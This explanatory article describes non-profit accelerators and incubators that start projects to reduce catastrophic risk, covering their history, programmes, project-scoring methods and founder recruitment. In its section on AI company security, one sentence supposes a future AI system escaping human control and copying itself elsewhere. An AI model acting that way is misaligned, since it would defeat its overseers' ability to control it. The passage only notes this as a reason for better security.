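# Accelerators for neglected projects that reduce long-term catastrophic risk

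## What these accelerators are, and who runs them

An accelerator is an organisation that helps new projects start or grow faster by providing money, advice and practical support. The model comes from the technology industry, where firms such as Y Combinator fund and coach young companies for a few months. A small group of non-profits uses it to create projects that nobody else is starting and that would lower the risk of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Some of these non-profits begin before a project exists. Their staff decide what is needed, look for a founder, and then provide money, bookkeeping and introductions. Building an organisation from an idea rather than from an existing team is called incubation, and "accelerator" in the broad sense includes incubators.

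Much of this work grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of the people involved also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

### Basic terms

Long-term catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage its future. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), an American non-profit that founds other organisations, gives examples on its donation page, *Future of Life Foundation*: an engineered virus that causes a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, a nuclear war, and dramatic new weapons that use AI. Many people in the field instead use the narrower term existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of a loss from which humanity never recovers. Philanthropists sort these dangers into cause areas, which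 are broad problems, such as pandemics or nuclear war, that they can compare when deciding where to give money.

A problem or project is neglected if it receives few resources relative to its importance. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), FLF's sister organisation, told Filan (2025) that FLI asked for research proposals on the concentration of power because plenty of people worry about it but few were studying it. In other cases, funding mostly makes work happen sooner. An example is the security of computing hardware, where Aguirre thinks the work will probably happen anyway, but much later than FLI would like.

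Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the accelerator. It can be small even when the people being helped are pleased with the help. In the summer of 2020, Jade Leung, a founder of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project (the LE project), advised three young organisations. They rated her sessions as very useful, but Leung concluded that she had mainly brought forward discussions the teams would have had anyway.

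### Why grants alone seemed too little

A grantmaker that waits for applications can choose only among the proposals it receives. If nobody with the right skills has thought of a project, or nobody wants to run it, adding money to the fund does not produce it. The founders of the LE project wanted a community that could carry out solutions at least as fast as it came up with them, which required people and ideas as well as funds. They thought longtermists lacked such a community and that this might not change by itself.

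A more recent version of the argument concerns AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) write that a lack of organisations seems to hold the field back, at least in part. They built a directory for founders after a colleague noticed he kept sending the same links to different prospective founders.

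The evidence for this diagnosis is fairly thin and comes mostly from people who run such programmes or want to. Leung and her co-founders, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan, relied on their own experience and on conversations within the effective altruism community, and they ended up disagreeing about how promising incubation was. A funder can also influence which projects are proposed without founding any itself. In its request for proposals on the concentration of power, FLI identified a gap and offered funding for work on it, though it still depended on researchers to apply.

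The FTX Future Fund gave money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By early 2022 its staff already had a long list of projects they wanted to help launch. In *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022), they offered $5,000 for every new idea they liked enough to add to the list. Entrants had one week, until 7 March. The staff's model entry was a centre that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and analyse all the genetic material in them to detect dangerous pathogens that nobody had yet described.

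The many entries varied widely. One person proposed that journals and funding bodies coordinate to discourage gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Another wanted to offer about 30 books to some 10,000 libraries, and a third suggested a charter city for effective altruists. The fund named six winners and 15 honourable mentions. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people had posted entries, compared the awards with the readers' votes. Only three of the winning ideas had been posted there publicly, and none of those was among the 75 highest-rated entries, whereas eight of the nine publicly posted honourable mentions were. Another reader pointed out that the most popular entry was also the oldest, so the votes were a poor measure of quality.

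The fund awarded its prizes for descriptions of projects. Entrants didn't have to carry out an idea or name someone who would. One commenter did announce a project similar to a proposal for health and productivity services, but did so on their own initiative. An incubator's job, by contrast, includes searching for a founder.

### Four ways of helping a project

Grant applicants bring both the idea and the team, and the funder decides based on their proposal. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes a fairly typical process. Staff check each application for fit and quality, then pass the strong ones to technical advisers. The whole review takes about three months, and grants are usually between $30,000 and $100,000. Rejected applicants get no individual feedback, so a good idea in a weak proposal may be lost.

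Acceleration in the narrow sense means helping a team that already exists, as Leung did with the three organisations in 2020. She ran strategy sessions on each team's theory of change (the steps by which a project is supposed to have its effect) and on how to measure results. She also offered help with hiring and introductions to mentors. The teams took up the strategy sessions more readily than the other help, which suggested to her that they were managing well enough without it.

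Incubation starts from an idea, often before anyone has agreed to lead it. Aguirre told Filan that FLF's work includes designing what the new institution will do, finding its leadership, and providing seed money (a new organisation's first funding) and early operational help. Condor Camp, a programme that looks for people in Brazil who could work on reducing existential risk, is one example of how incubation can go. Its director, Carmen Medina, describes its development in a testimonial on the *Existential Security Incubation* page of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Renan Araujo, a researcher there, began by studying the idea. A pilot (a small, cheap trial) followed, and then a year of experiments. Medina then took over from Araujo as director, and Rethink Priorities continued to hold the project's money.

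That last arrangement is fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity holds the money and legal responsibility for a project that has no legal entity of its own. Projects use it mostly for administrative reasons. Some grantmakers give only to American public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive, as Ashgro explains to projects it hopes to sponsor in *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. The LE project itself had a sponsor. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, made its $180,000 grant for Leung's incubator to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which acted as sponsor. A sponsor need not have had any part in the idea. The Players Philanthropy Fund sponsors more than 600 projects of every sort.

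Organisations use all these labels loosely. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* in 2025, which its announcement described as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows received $25,000 to $50,000 to build prototypes of AI tools that would help people judge what is true, decide well and coordinate, and FLF said it might help some of them launch an organisation afterwards. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, despite its name, is a four-to-five-week course for individual engineers.

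Loose terms such as "supporting" make it hard to tell how much credit an accelerator deserves for a project. Rethink Priorities says it has a record of "launching and/or supporting" four projects: Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and ERA. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, an outside profile, likewise lists Epoch and ERA together among projects that the organisation sponsored or incubated. For Condor Camp, the director says the idea came from Rethink Priorities. Without a similar account of the other three, the claim could mean anything from inventing a project to running its payroll.

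### A short history

The LE project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with a team of one to three people. It tried several pilots, including a fellowship for would-be founders, and spent about $300,000. It closed mainly because its founders left for other work or study.

The FTX Future Fund followed with its ideas competition in March 2022. The fund collapsed that November when FTX went bankrupt, ending a source of money for ambitious new projects.

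In July 2022, before the collapse, Rethink Priorities set up a Special Projects team to sponsor and support outside projects. By Impala's count, the team received 71 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship and supported 12 projects. After the collapse, in 2023, Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team (XST) turned from general longtermist research to incubation. Rethink Priorities (2023) announced in a June strategy update that four XST members would drop their other plans and work only on a longtermist incubator. In an appeal for funds, it said they aimed to help launch one highly promising project by the end of November 2023. Ben Snodin, a manager on the team, wrote in December that XST had run one project internally and hoped to launch another outside the organisation in early January.

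FLF had only two staff, up from one shortly before, when Aguirre described it in the interview published in February 2025. It had fully launched one organisation, an AI policy research group named CARMA. It had also taken over Wise Ancestors, a project first funded by FLI that works to prevent the extinction of other species and to store their genetic data.

Programmes devoted to AI safety have since multiplied. Catalyze Impact is one of the more productive, measured by the number of organizations it has started. Its *AI safety incubation program applications open* says the programme begins with an online phase in which participants work on joint projects to see whether they would make good co-founders. Its *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* lists the ventures that came out of one winter round, which were mostly untested. One was seeking $400,000, as donations or investment, to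 pay three technical co-founders and cover other start-up costs.

### Programmes in 2026

The table below draws mainly on two directories, the *Founder Toolkit* (Robertson and colleagues, version of 24 March 2026) and the *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin 2026, dated 4 November). The *Map* covers routes into AI research for people outside the usual hiring channels. The entry for Surplus relies on what its founder, Chen, says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Application windows are short and most programmes take one or two intakes a year, so the last column gives a date where there is one.

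| Programme and who runs it | What it offers | Kind of venture | AI only or broader | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation | Choice and design of new organisations, search for leaders, seed money, early operational support | New organisations; FLF itself is a non-profit | Broader: also nuclear technology and biotechnology | *Founder Toolkit*, March 2026 |
| Catalyze Impact | Co-founder matching, mentors, seed funding, an in-person building phase | Research organisations, with access to donors and investors | AI only | *Founder Toolkit*, March 2026 |
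| Halcyon Futures | Help for leaders from business, policy and academia who take on ambitious projects | New organisations, such as Goodfire and Transluce | AI only | *Founder Toolkit*, March 2026 |
| Seldon Lab | 12 weeks in San Francisco | For-profit companies at the earliest funding stage | AI only | *Founder Toolkit*, March 2026 |
| 5050, run by Fifty Years | 12 to 14 weeks for scientists and engineers | Start-up companies | AI only | *Founder Toolkit*, March 2026 |
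| Def/acc at Entrepreneur First | Incubation of "defensive" technology | Technology ventures | Broader: technological risk in general | *Founder Toolkit*, March 2026 |
| AI Nodes, Foresight Institute | Grants, computing power, offices in San Francisco and Berlin | Non-profit or for-profit; companies must explain why they need a grant | Broader: also AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology | Foresight Institute; applications due 31 October 2026 |
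| MATS Residency, incubation track | Salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, computing power, advisers | Organisations that residents may go on to found | AI only | Larkin; next window March 2027 |
| Astra Fellowship, Constellation | Five months in Berkeley at $8,400 a month | New organisations, or a move into AI safety work | AI only | Larkin; expressions of interest open, November 2026 |
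| Surplus, Austin Chen | Incubation of software projects | Software for AI safety and effective altruism | Broader | Chen, undated |

BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI governance, also planned an Incubator Week in San Francisco, with applications due on 11 November 2026. The two Berkeley-linked programmes in the table, MATS and Astra, select individuals and pay them to work. The resident or fellow decides whether to start an organisation, unlike at FLF, where the staff choose the organisation first.

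Six of the ten programmes deal only with AI. Companies became common on the list more recently. In 2021 the LE project's founders reported finding almost no longtermist ideas suited to a conventional start-up founder, with a product to sell and a quick path to growth. By March 2026 the *Founder Toolkit* listed at least ten venture investors interested in AI safety. One of them, the Anthology Fund, has $100 million from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and the AI developer Anthropic for AI start-ups in general, including some that work on safety tools. Another, Metaplanet, belongs to the investor Jaan Tallinn, and its profits go towards AI safety non-profits. Most venture investors need a business that can repay them, so a project with nothing to sell, such as Condor Camp's search for talent in Brazil, still depends on donors.

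## Deciding which projects should exist

An incubator often chooses an idea before it looks for someone to run it. *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon, 2023) lists twenty projects that XST, the incubation team at Rethink Priorities, was considering, and explains in some detail how the team narrowed them down from about 300.

### From 300 ideas to twenty

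The team came up with about a fifth of the 300 ideas by brainstorming. Other people suggested the rest, some in response to a public call. Three researchers then scored the ideas using a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each idea. In this model, the researcher scores an idea on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much the criterion matters, and adds up the results.

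One or two specialists from the relevant fields reviewed the highest-scoring ideas and picked out any that seemed especially promising or unpromising. A researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The team spoke to specialists again about some ideas. One researcher then removed the sensitive projects, chose 20 of the rest to publish and proposed a top five, which other team members reviewed. Rethink Priorities estimated that the process took about 100 hours of work.

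On its incubation page, Rethink Priorities names five criteria:

- Potential impact is how much the project could reduce existential risk. XST scored this as if the founders did an excellent job, better than about nine in ten teams would, because it expected most of the overall benefit to come from a few very successful projects.
- Cost is what the project would take to run. The researchers usually relied on a rough proxy.
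- Downside risk is the chance that the project makes matters worse.
- Pilotability is how easily someone could run a pilot.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the area receives.

The impact scores were basically guesses, since nobody has measured the effects of most projects of this kind. The criteria had also changed within a year. Rethink Priorities' strategy for 2023 described an earlier model that scored tractability (how feasible it is to make progress) and whether Rethink Priorities was unusually well placed to help, but not pilotability or neglectedness. XST built that model in 2022 to find "megaprojects" that could absorb very large amounts of money and staff, but most of the ideas it liked best looked worthwhile even when small.

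The twenty published ideas were still provisional. XST thought there was about a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research, roughly the same rate as in its previous round. Researchers used this time to look for serious dangers and other reasons to abandon the idea, and to write a plan detailed enough to show to a possible founder. XST aimed to have five such plans by the end of June 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal* came out of this work and sets out a plan for a scenario analysis group for AI safety strategy.

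XST seriously considered 19 ideas in 2023 and took four of them to the stage of looking for founders, according to Snodin, who led the team. That is about a fifth, well below what the 40% figure might suggest. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team could set an idea aside for lack of time or a suitable founder as well as for a flaw in the idea. But Snodin also wrote that ideas needed much more work than expected before the team felt fairly confident in them, and that the team spent many hours on projects it then decided not to pursue.

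### Three projects from the list

XST did not publish detailed reasons for its project rankings, but its descriptions show what the team valued in each project. Three of its top five illustrate different strengths.

One idea was to improve computer and information security at the leading AI companies. The potential impact was high because better security could stop thieves from taking a powerful model, keep dangerous information from spreading, and make it harder for a future AI system that had escaped human control to copy itself elsewhere. The companies already had reasons to hire good security staff, which counted against the idea. XST answered that top specialists were scarce and that the work might require people who understood existential risk well. It suggested steering existing specialists towards the companies.

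Another project would have helped AI companies coordinate. A company that slows down to make its models safe may fall behind a competitor, and an agreement on common standards could reduce that risk. Several research groups, including one at Rethink Priorities, were already working on possible standards. XST thought the later steps of finalising the proposals, bringing the companies together and getting them to agree were neglected. Soon after the list appeared, some of the leading developers announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and XST came to see the project as less neglected and probably harder to do.

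The only top-five project outside AI was a search for customers for technologies that protect against pandemics. The main example was far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can reduce the spread of airborne pathogens indoors. Most companies selling far-UVC lamps were small, with few customers and erratic orders. Steadier demand could lower prices and keep manufacturers in business until a pandemic made their products urgently needed. XST proposed market research and trials with particular industries, such as factory farming, rather than another lamp company. Someone could do this work cheaply before committing to anything larger. The approach only suits technologies that are nearly ready to use, which excludes many that would be useful against pandemics.

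Eleven of the twenty projects dealt only with AI, and five dealt only with pandemics and dangerous pathogens. The researchers stated that they assumed AI accounts for a large majority of all existential risk. Someone who puts the risk from AI lower could follow the same steps and get a very different list.

### Commissioning an idea or choosing among applicants

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) planned to work in a similar order. According to its undated job advertisement, *Researcher (General)*, FLF would look for gaps in existing efforts to reduce large-scale risks, decide which new organisations should exist to fill them, recruit founders, and then give the founders money and practical support. It hoped to help create an average of three to five organisations a year for five years.

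The researcher was to do most of the first two steps. The job included testing whether an idea was feasible, looking for ways it could do harm, consulting experts, estimating its likely effect and helping to select the organisations FLF would pursue. FLF already had a preliminary list of ideas it felt positive about. A companion advertisement, the Future of Life Foundation's *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead*, shows that ideas came before founders, since the recruiter was to find people suited to ideas FLF had already selected. The founders then had to develop FLF's research into a convincing proposal before they received substantial funding, so people who would have to spend years on the idea examined it again. FLF did not say how many ideas it expected to consider or how it would compare them, so its method is harder to assess than XST's.

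The Future of Life Foundation has since added other methods. *Project Development Lead*, a later advertisement, mentions asking particular people and organisations to apply for grants, and building first versions of products in-house or with contractors. In its 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning, the foundation chose the field and left participants to explore possible applications before they built prototypes, so the fellows supplied much of the idea themselves.

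When a funder chooses among applicants, the applicants have even more say in which projects exist. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) appealed for applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund had $20 million to $40 million to give away in that round. Shapira was one of six recommenders on its main track, and two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, had three each. Tallinn publishes a list of things he would like to see, including certification for large data centres, limits on the speed of training runs and a global off switch for AI, but leaves it to applicants to turn them into projects.

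A grantmaker might never have received an application for the far-UVC project. A manufacturer has little reason to research the market for its whole industry, and a pandemic researcher may know nothing about selling equipment to farms. An incubator can notice this gap and look for someone to fill it, but only if its own staff think of the idea and take it seriously.

The founders of STABL, a new non-profit research organisation, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. They expect slow change in people and organisations to limit how fast AI transforms society, so they want to study those limits and reform the institutions involved. An incubator whose staff believed that superintelligent AI would quickly overcome these limits would have had little reason to look for a founder for STABL. An open call for applications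 at least gives people with an unfashionable view a chance to make their case.

The two methods also require different knowledge. A grantmaker has to judge whether a proposal makes sense and whether the applicants can carry it out, and the applicants do much of the explaining. An incubator that commissions a project must find out for itself who already works in the field, what they have tried and why a gap remains. XST's researchers said they were not specialists in the subjects on their list and had probably overlooked relevant work. At least once, they investigated an area fairly thoroughly, concluded that it had a significant gap, and then found it crowded with other projects.

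Snodin came to think a team might do better to build knowledge and contacts in one field, such as American AI policy, before considering specific projects. FLF advertised for a general researcher with broad knowledge, from AI governance and nuclear conflict to climate change and recovery after a global catastrophe. It was also hiring an AI safety specialist, which may have made lack of depth less of a problem in that field.

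Snodin also had doubts because some funders suspected that handing an idea to a founder doesn't work very well, and that founders do better when they work out the idea themselves. Many of the AI projects XST considered also didn't need a new organisation. For example, a research agenda may only need an existing team willing to take it on. Commissioning makes most sense when the incubator knows the field well and has checked that no existing organisation could easily do the work. XST often lacked that knowledge, and it had a list of 300 ideas to get through.

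### The value of starting sooner

Some worthwhile projects would eventually happen without an accelerator, but they can still be worth supporting because people get the safeguards sooner. XST included better technology for monitoring and evaluating AI systems on its list, and Rethink Priorities argued that speeding up this work could be important "even if market forces would eventually fill the gap". The director of FLF's sister organisation made much the same case for secure computing hardware.

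A simple calculation shows how much this might be worth:

Net gain = (years gained × benefit per year × chance of success) − expected harm

Suppose a monitoring tool would arrive in four years without an accelerator and in one year with its help. The accelerator's counterfactual impact is then three years of the tool's benefit. The table compares this project with a plan for feeding a region after a crop failure, which provides less benefit per year but would take others longer to produce. All numbers are illustrative, and benefits and harms are in the same arbitrary units.

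| Project | Years gained | Benefit per year | Chance of success | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool, due in four years without help | 3 | 10 | 50% | 3 | 12 |
| Food plan, due in six years without help | 5 | 2 | 60% | 1 | 5 |
| Monitoring tool, due in 18 months without help | 0.5 | 10 | 50% | 3 | −0.5 |

The monitoring tool is much better than the food plan if the project makes it available three years sooner. If somebody else would have built the same tool only six months later, it is worse than the food plan and does slightly more harm than good. It needs to arrive about seven months sooner to break even and just over a year and a half sooner to match the food plan.

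An accelerator therefore has to estimate when others would act, and it shouldn't rely only on the most likely date. Say there is an 80% chance that someone else would deliver the tool six months later and a 20% chance that nobody would for another ten years. The average gain is then 2.4 years, and the net gain is 9. The unlikely ten-year delay accounts for 2 of the 2.4 years, so it would be a mistake to reject the tool just because a competitor will probably build it soon.

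The formula treats every year as equally valuable, which is often wrong for catastrophic risks. If the main danger falls in the second and third years, a tool that arrives after one year may provide nearly all of its protection in those two years. If the danger is ten years away, both the early version and the later one arrive in time, so the earlier start is worth much less. The formula also leaves out the good that the money and the founder's time would have done elsewhere, which an accelerator should subtract.

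Speed can also add to the harm. XST warned that a badly run programme to find new alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could make later efforts harder, especially if it were one of the first in its area. Suppose a poor programme starts in year one and deters people whom a better programme would have recruited in year four. The accelerator has then lost its investment and also damaged the project that would have existed without it.

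### Scoring three invented projects

Estimating arrival dates for 300 ideas would take far longer than two minutes per idea. A weighted factor model is quicker, but its results can depend heavily on the weights. The next table applies XST's five criteria to three invented projects: a hotline on which AI companies tell one another about dangerous incidents, a team that investigates accidents at virus laboratories, and a trial of air filters in schools.

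The scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is always better, so a 5 for cost means cheap and a 5 for downside risk means safe. The scores and weights are illustrative and do not come from XST.

| Criterion | Weight | Incident hotline | Accident investigators | School air filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential impact | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Downside risk | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pilotability | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
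| Neglectedness | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **35** | **33** | **31** |
| **Total if downside risk has a weight of 4** | | **37** | **39** | **41** |

The hotline ranks first under the initial weights because of its high potential impact. It is also the most dangerous of the three projects, since companies could use it to learn about methods that make their own models more powerful. If the weight on downside risk rises from 2 to 3, all three projects tie at 36, and at 4 the order reverses, with the school air filters first.

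A team can't determine by experiment whether the right weight is 2 or 4. The choice reflects how cautious its members are, and they may not realise how much depends on it. The scores are no more certain. If a researcher gave the accident investigators 5 for impact instead of 4, their original total would rise to 37 and they would overtake the hotline. A one-point difference between scores given after two minutes' thought is hardly a disagreement. Presenting a lead of 35 to 33 as a finding would imply more precision than the judgements behind it have.

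XST's 2022 model partly allowed for this. The team sorted projects into broad groups by their average rank and by how much the researchers' rankings varied. Three researchers might all rank one idea tenth, while another idea gets ranks of 1, 2 and 27. Both average ten, but the team needs to discuss what the third researcher noticed about the second idea.

Another weakness is that the scores are added together. With the original weights, a project could get the lowest possible score for impact and still total 34 if it were cheap, safe, easy to pilot and completely neglected. That would put it ahead of the accident investigators, even though it would achieve almost nothing. Neglectedness should count in a project's favor only if the project is useful, but a simple sum adds the same points either way. The speed-up formula avoids this by multiplying the time gained by the benefit, so a project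 with no benefit scores zero however much time it gains.

Adding scores also allows a large potential benefit to offset a serious danger. A team could instead set a minimum score for safety and reject the hotline for falling below it, whatever its other scores. XST counted downside risk as one score among several in its quick screening, but expected to abandon some ideas because of that risk alone after studying them more closely.

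Snodin later concluded that the weighted model was probably not the best choice. He recalled that its results differed little from the team's first impressions, and that the researchers knew too little about each project when they scored it. In hindsight, he would have put more effort into understanding the views of people at the centre of work on AI risk. He recognised that this could introduce bias and groupthink, but thought their knowledge of the field would more than make up for it.

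Quick scoring still seems a reasonable way to set aside most of a list of 300, because it makes researchers ask the same questions about every idea and takes only a few days' work. It's a poor way to choose among the last few projects, because by then the team has time to spend ten hours on each one and talk to the people who know it best.

### Why others may have left an idea alone

A project can be neglected because nobody has thought of it, because the right people are busy, or because capable people looked into it and decided it was a bad idea. These cases look the same from the outside. XST's model did not directly account for why a project had not already happened, although the researchers considered related questions about feasibility and impact. If a model awards points for neglectedness, an idea may score highly because experts have repeatedly turned it down.

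Sometimes an apparent gap doesn't exist. XST suggested a comprehensive database of AI incidents that could have led to a catastrophe. It knew of an existing database and of several organisations, including the OECD, with similar plans, so it advised founders to check that a gap remained. A web search won't find projects that are being planned privately or were quietly abandoned, so an incubator has to ask people in the field which projects they have considered and why they stopped. An idea dropped for lack of money may still be good, but if a pilot failed, the incubator needs to know what it would do differently.

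The more serious problem arises when an idea is harmful and one group acting alone can cause the harm. Suppose ten groups independently consider such a project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. There is about a 65% chance that at least one starts it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic group decides whether the project happens, even if every group is careful and well-meaning.

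If a group went ahead only when at least one of the other nine had independently reached the same view, the chance of the harmful project starting would fall to about 26%. The groups must be independent, because organisations that share funders, friends and assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes. Giving every group a veto would be too cautious. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it.

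XST's list contains several projects of this kind. One is to help the AI companies coordinate. More people attempting this could easily make agreement harder, so Rethink Priorities advised anyone interested to work with others in the field and not act unilaterally. It said it would probably encourage only a few well-placed people to attempt this project or any of three others. One of those three is to bring more people into AI policy, where a clumsy effort could spread harmful ideas or damage the reputation of AI safety. The other two are a watchdog to expose dangerous practices at biological laboratories and a campaign against programmes that collect unknown viruses from the wild. Both would involve founders in a heated public dispute about laboratory research.

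Secrecy makes such coordination harder. XST left some of its most promising ideas off the public list because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky. That was probably sensible, since even a description can draw attention to a dangerous possibility. But someone else who thinks of one of these projects cannot tell whether XST rejected it, is working on it or never considered it. The team also asked readers for reasons its ideas might be worse than it thought, but readers could only assess the published ones. For the riskiest ideas, a would-be founder has to ask around privately before starting.

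## Finding people to found the projects

An incubator that has settled on an idea still needs someone to spend several years on it. That person must be able to start an organisation, understand the risk it addresses, and be free to leave what they are doing now. Incubators look for such people by approaching them directly, inviting applications, bringing would-be founders together, or hiring a founder before there is a project to run.

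### The LE project's year of trials

Leung, Clifford and Kagan had enough money during the year or so they ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. Open Philanthropy followed its first grant with another $500,000 in September 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in effective altruism, made $200,000 available for individual entrepreneurs, but most of it went unused.

In June 2020 the team sent two surveys and received more than 250 responses from people who saw themselves as possible or current longtermist entrepreneurs. Referrals brought its contact list to over 400. Fewer than 25 of the respondents had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. Forty long interviews in early 2021 produced similar findings, and the team estimated that there were one to three dozen such people. The longtermist experience required was only roughly one or two years of work in a relevant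 field, such as AI safety or biological risk.

Survey respondents said they lacked time or access to funding. Most interviewees said money wasn't holding them back, though some did not know how to reach funders without the right connections. More often, the interviewees lacked good advisers and a structure to work in.

The team tried to provide both in autumn 2020 through a ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people. The fellows arrived without a settled project idea and spent an average of 16 hours a week looking for one, with weekly coaching, group meetings and introductions to advisers. The programme cost about $80,000, including $30,000 in stipends. It also took about 1,300 hours of staff and adviser time, nearly as many as the fellows worked.

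One fellow dropped out. The other nine ended up as two pairs and five people working alone, and each of these seven groups could seek up to $100,000 from a panel of four evaluators. Five applied and the panel rejected two of them. The other three had different outcomes:

- Josh Jacobson accepted $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to protect life and raise productivity, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war or earthquakes.
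- One team received an offer of $30,000 to spend three months exploring ways to build the effective altruism community. Its members decided to pursue other work that would do more for their careers.
- One person received an invitation to apply for $16,000 to support a change of career, and found a job in a related area instead.

A commenter asked whether larger offers would have changed these decisions. A member of the team replied that the panel had more than $300,000 to give but kept the sums small because it was unsure what the recipients would do. The fellows liked the programme, but the funders did not fully trust them to make their ideas work unsupervised. In retrospect, the team thought its enthusiasm had stopped it from challenging the fellows on the limits of their expertise.

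In the spring of 2021 the team started from ideas instead. It picked 15 from existing lists, where most had at most a few paragraphs of explanation, and looked for a respected adviser, or "idea patron", for each. It then approached 50 people who might lead one of the projects. Ninety per cent replied and 24%, or about 12 people, applied to be the founder.

Yet only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where the patron assessed candidates. Some patrons decided the timing was wrong, and others became less keen as they discussed the details. Several ideas needed a research project before anyone could tell whether an organisation made sense. Most patrons also wanted continuing support for the founder, which the team couldn't promise because it didn't know how long the incubator would last.

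It lasted only a few more weeks. One founder had already left in the autumn of 2020 to take an unexpected job offer that seemed more valuable. Another chose graduate school, and the third didn't want to carry on alone. The decisions were mostly personal, but the three acknowledged that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

### How scarce suitable founders are

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found hundreds of interested junior people but very few it would trust with an ambitious project on AI or biological risk. Its founders doubted that they had the right background themselves. They recommended several specialised incubators, each led by people who knew its field, and advised against a longtermist copy of Y Combinator. A technology incubator can choose among tens of thousands of entrepreneurs and loses only its investment when a company fails, whereas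 a longtermist one has a few hundred possible founders and might back a project that does more harm than good.

One reader, An1lam, thought this standard was too high. If plenty of experienced longtermist founders already existed, there would be less need for an incubator. As far as An1lam knew, the people who started GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had not founded similar organisations before. Y Combinator also began with a smaller pool of founders to choose from, which its success helped enlarge. An1lam worried that so much talk of experience and possible harm would discourage people who ought to try.

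Leung agreed that an incubator should help inexperienced people become founders. She said the team had meant only that few people were ready to start a substantial organisation straight away. She still wanted founders to think harder about harm than they would at an ordinary start-up, and would support a risky project if its founder had reasonable ways to limit the danger. Another commenter contrasted AI and biology with the early internet, where the founders of Dropbox could become the world's experts on storing files online just by working on it, and a failure would have hurt few people.

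An1lam's examples show that first-time founders can succeed, but they leave out everyone who tried and failed. The fellowship is weak evidence the other way. Only one of its ten participants accepted funding for a project, but the participants worked part-time for ten weeks and also had to find an idea.

The field may be partly responsible for its own shortage of founders. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by the founder of an AI safety organisation, argues that researchers get more status, better pay and better access to advisers than founders do, so talented people have little reason to start an organisation. It also argues that sceptical and cautious people are the most likely to worry about AI and the least likely to launch a company. At MATS, a large research training programme, applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers going on to work in the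 field grew only 1.25-fold. A lack of new organisations could explain that gap, but so could a lack of funding or experienced supervisors. The essay's author admits to thin evidence and an obvious conflict of interest.

Incubators in other fields report a similar shortage. Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, has started about 50 charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare. It used to launch only two to four animal charities a year despite having enough good ideas, and it blames the low number on a lack of talent and of funding for charities past their first stage. Its work has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it has recruited founders for longer than most incubators and published more about how it does so.

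### Four ways to recruit

FLF headhunts founders for organisations that its staff have already chosen. This makes most sense when a project needs rare knowledge or contacts. In 2022 Ambitious Impact recommended a charity to persuade governments to spend foreign aid on programmes with better evidence. The Center for Effective Aid Policy started on that plan and closed in 2024, largely because its founders had no existing relationships in the agencies they hoped to influence. In *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track*, Ambitious Impact says it is now looking for someone who has spent years in or near such an agency to try again.

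A recruiter can reduce the risk to candidates. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wanted a second co-founder for a project that would support AI safety groups. The job depended on funding that had not yet arrived, so CEA offered to pay for work done in the meantime. It planned to make the project independent or fiscally sponsored within four months.

An open call can bring in people whom the staff would not have thought to approach. In 2019 Charity Entrepreneurship received 145 applications, accepted 17 people and ended up with 13 participants, who founded about five charities. Selection took about 213 hours of staff time, or 16 hours per participant. The applicants together spent an estimated 585 hours. One applicant said this estimate was too low and reported spending almost eight hours on a final task that was supposed to take three to five.

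Open calls can still favour insiders. Thirty per cent of Charity Entrepreneurship's 2019 applicants said they had little or no familiarity with effective altruism, and it accepted none of them. Theory of Change Makers, an incubator for Spanish-speaking Latin America, looked more widely. It chose 20 people from nearly 200, and most of their combined work experience was in the social sector. Many had proposed organisations that would tackle poverty, education, health and the environment all at once. When the staff explained why a new charity should focus on one intervention, nearly all of them agreed.

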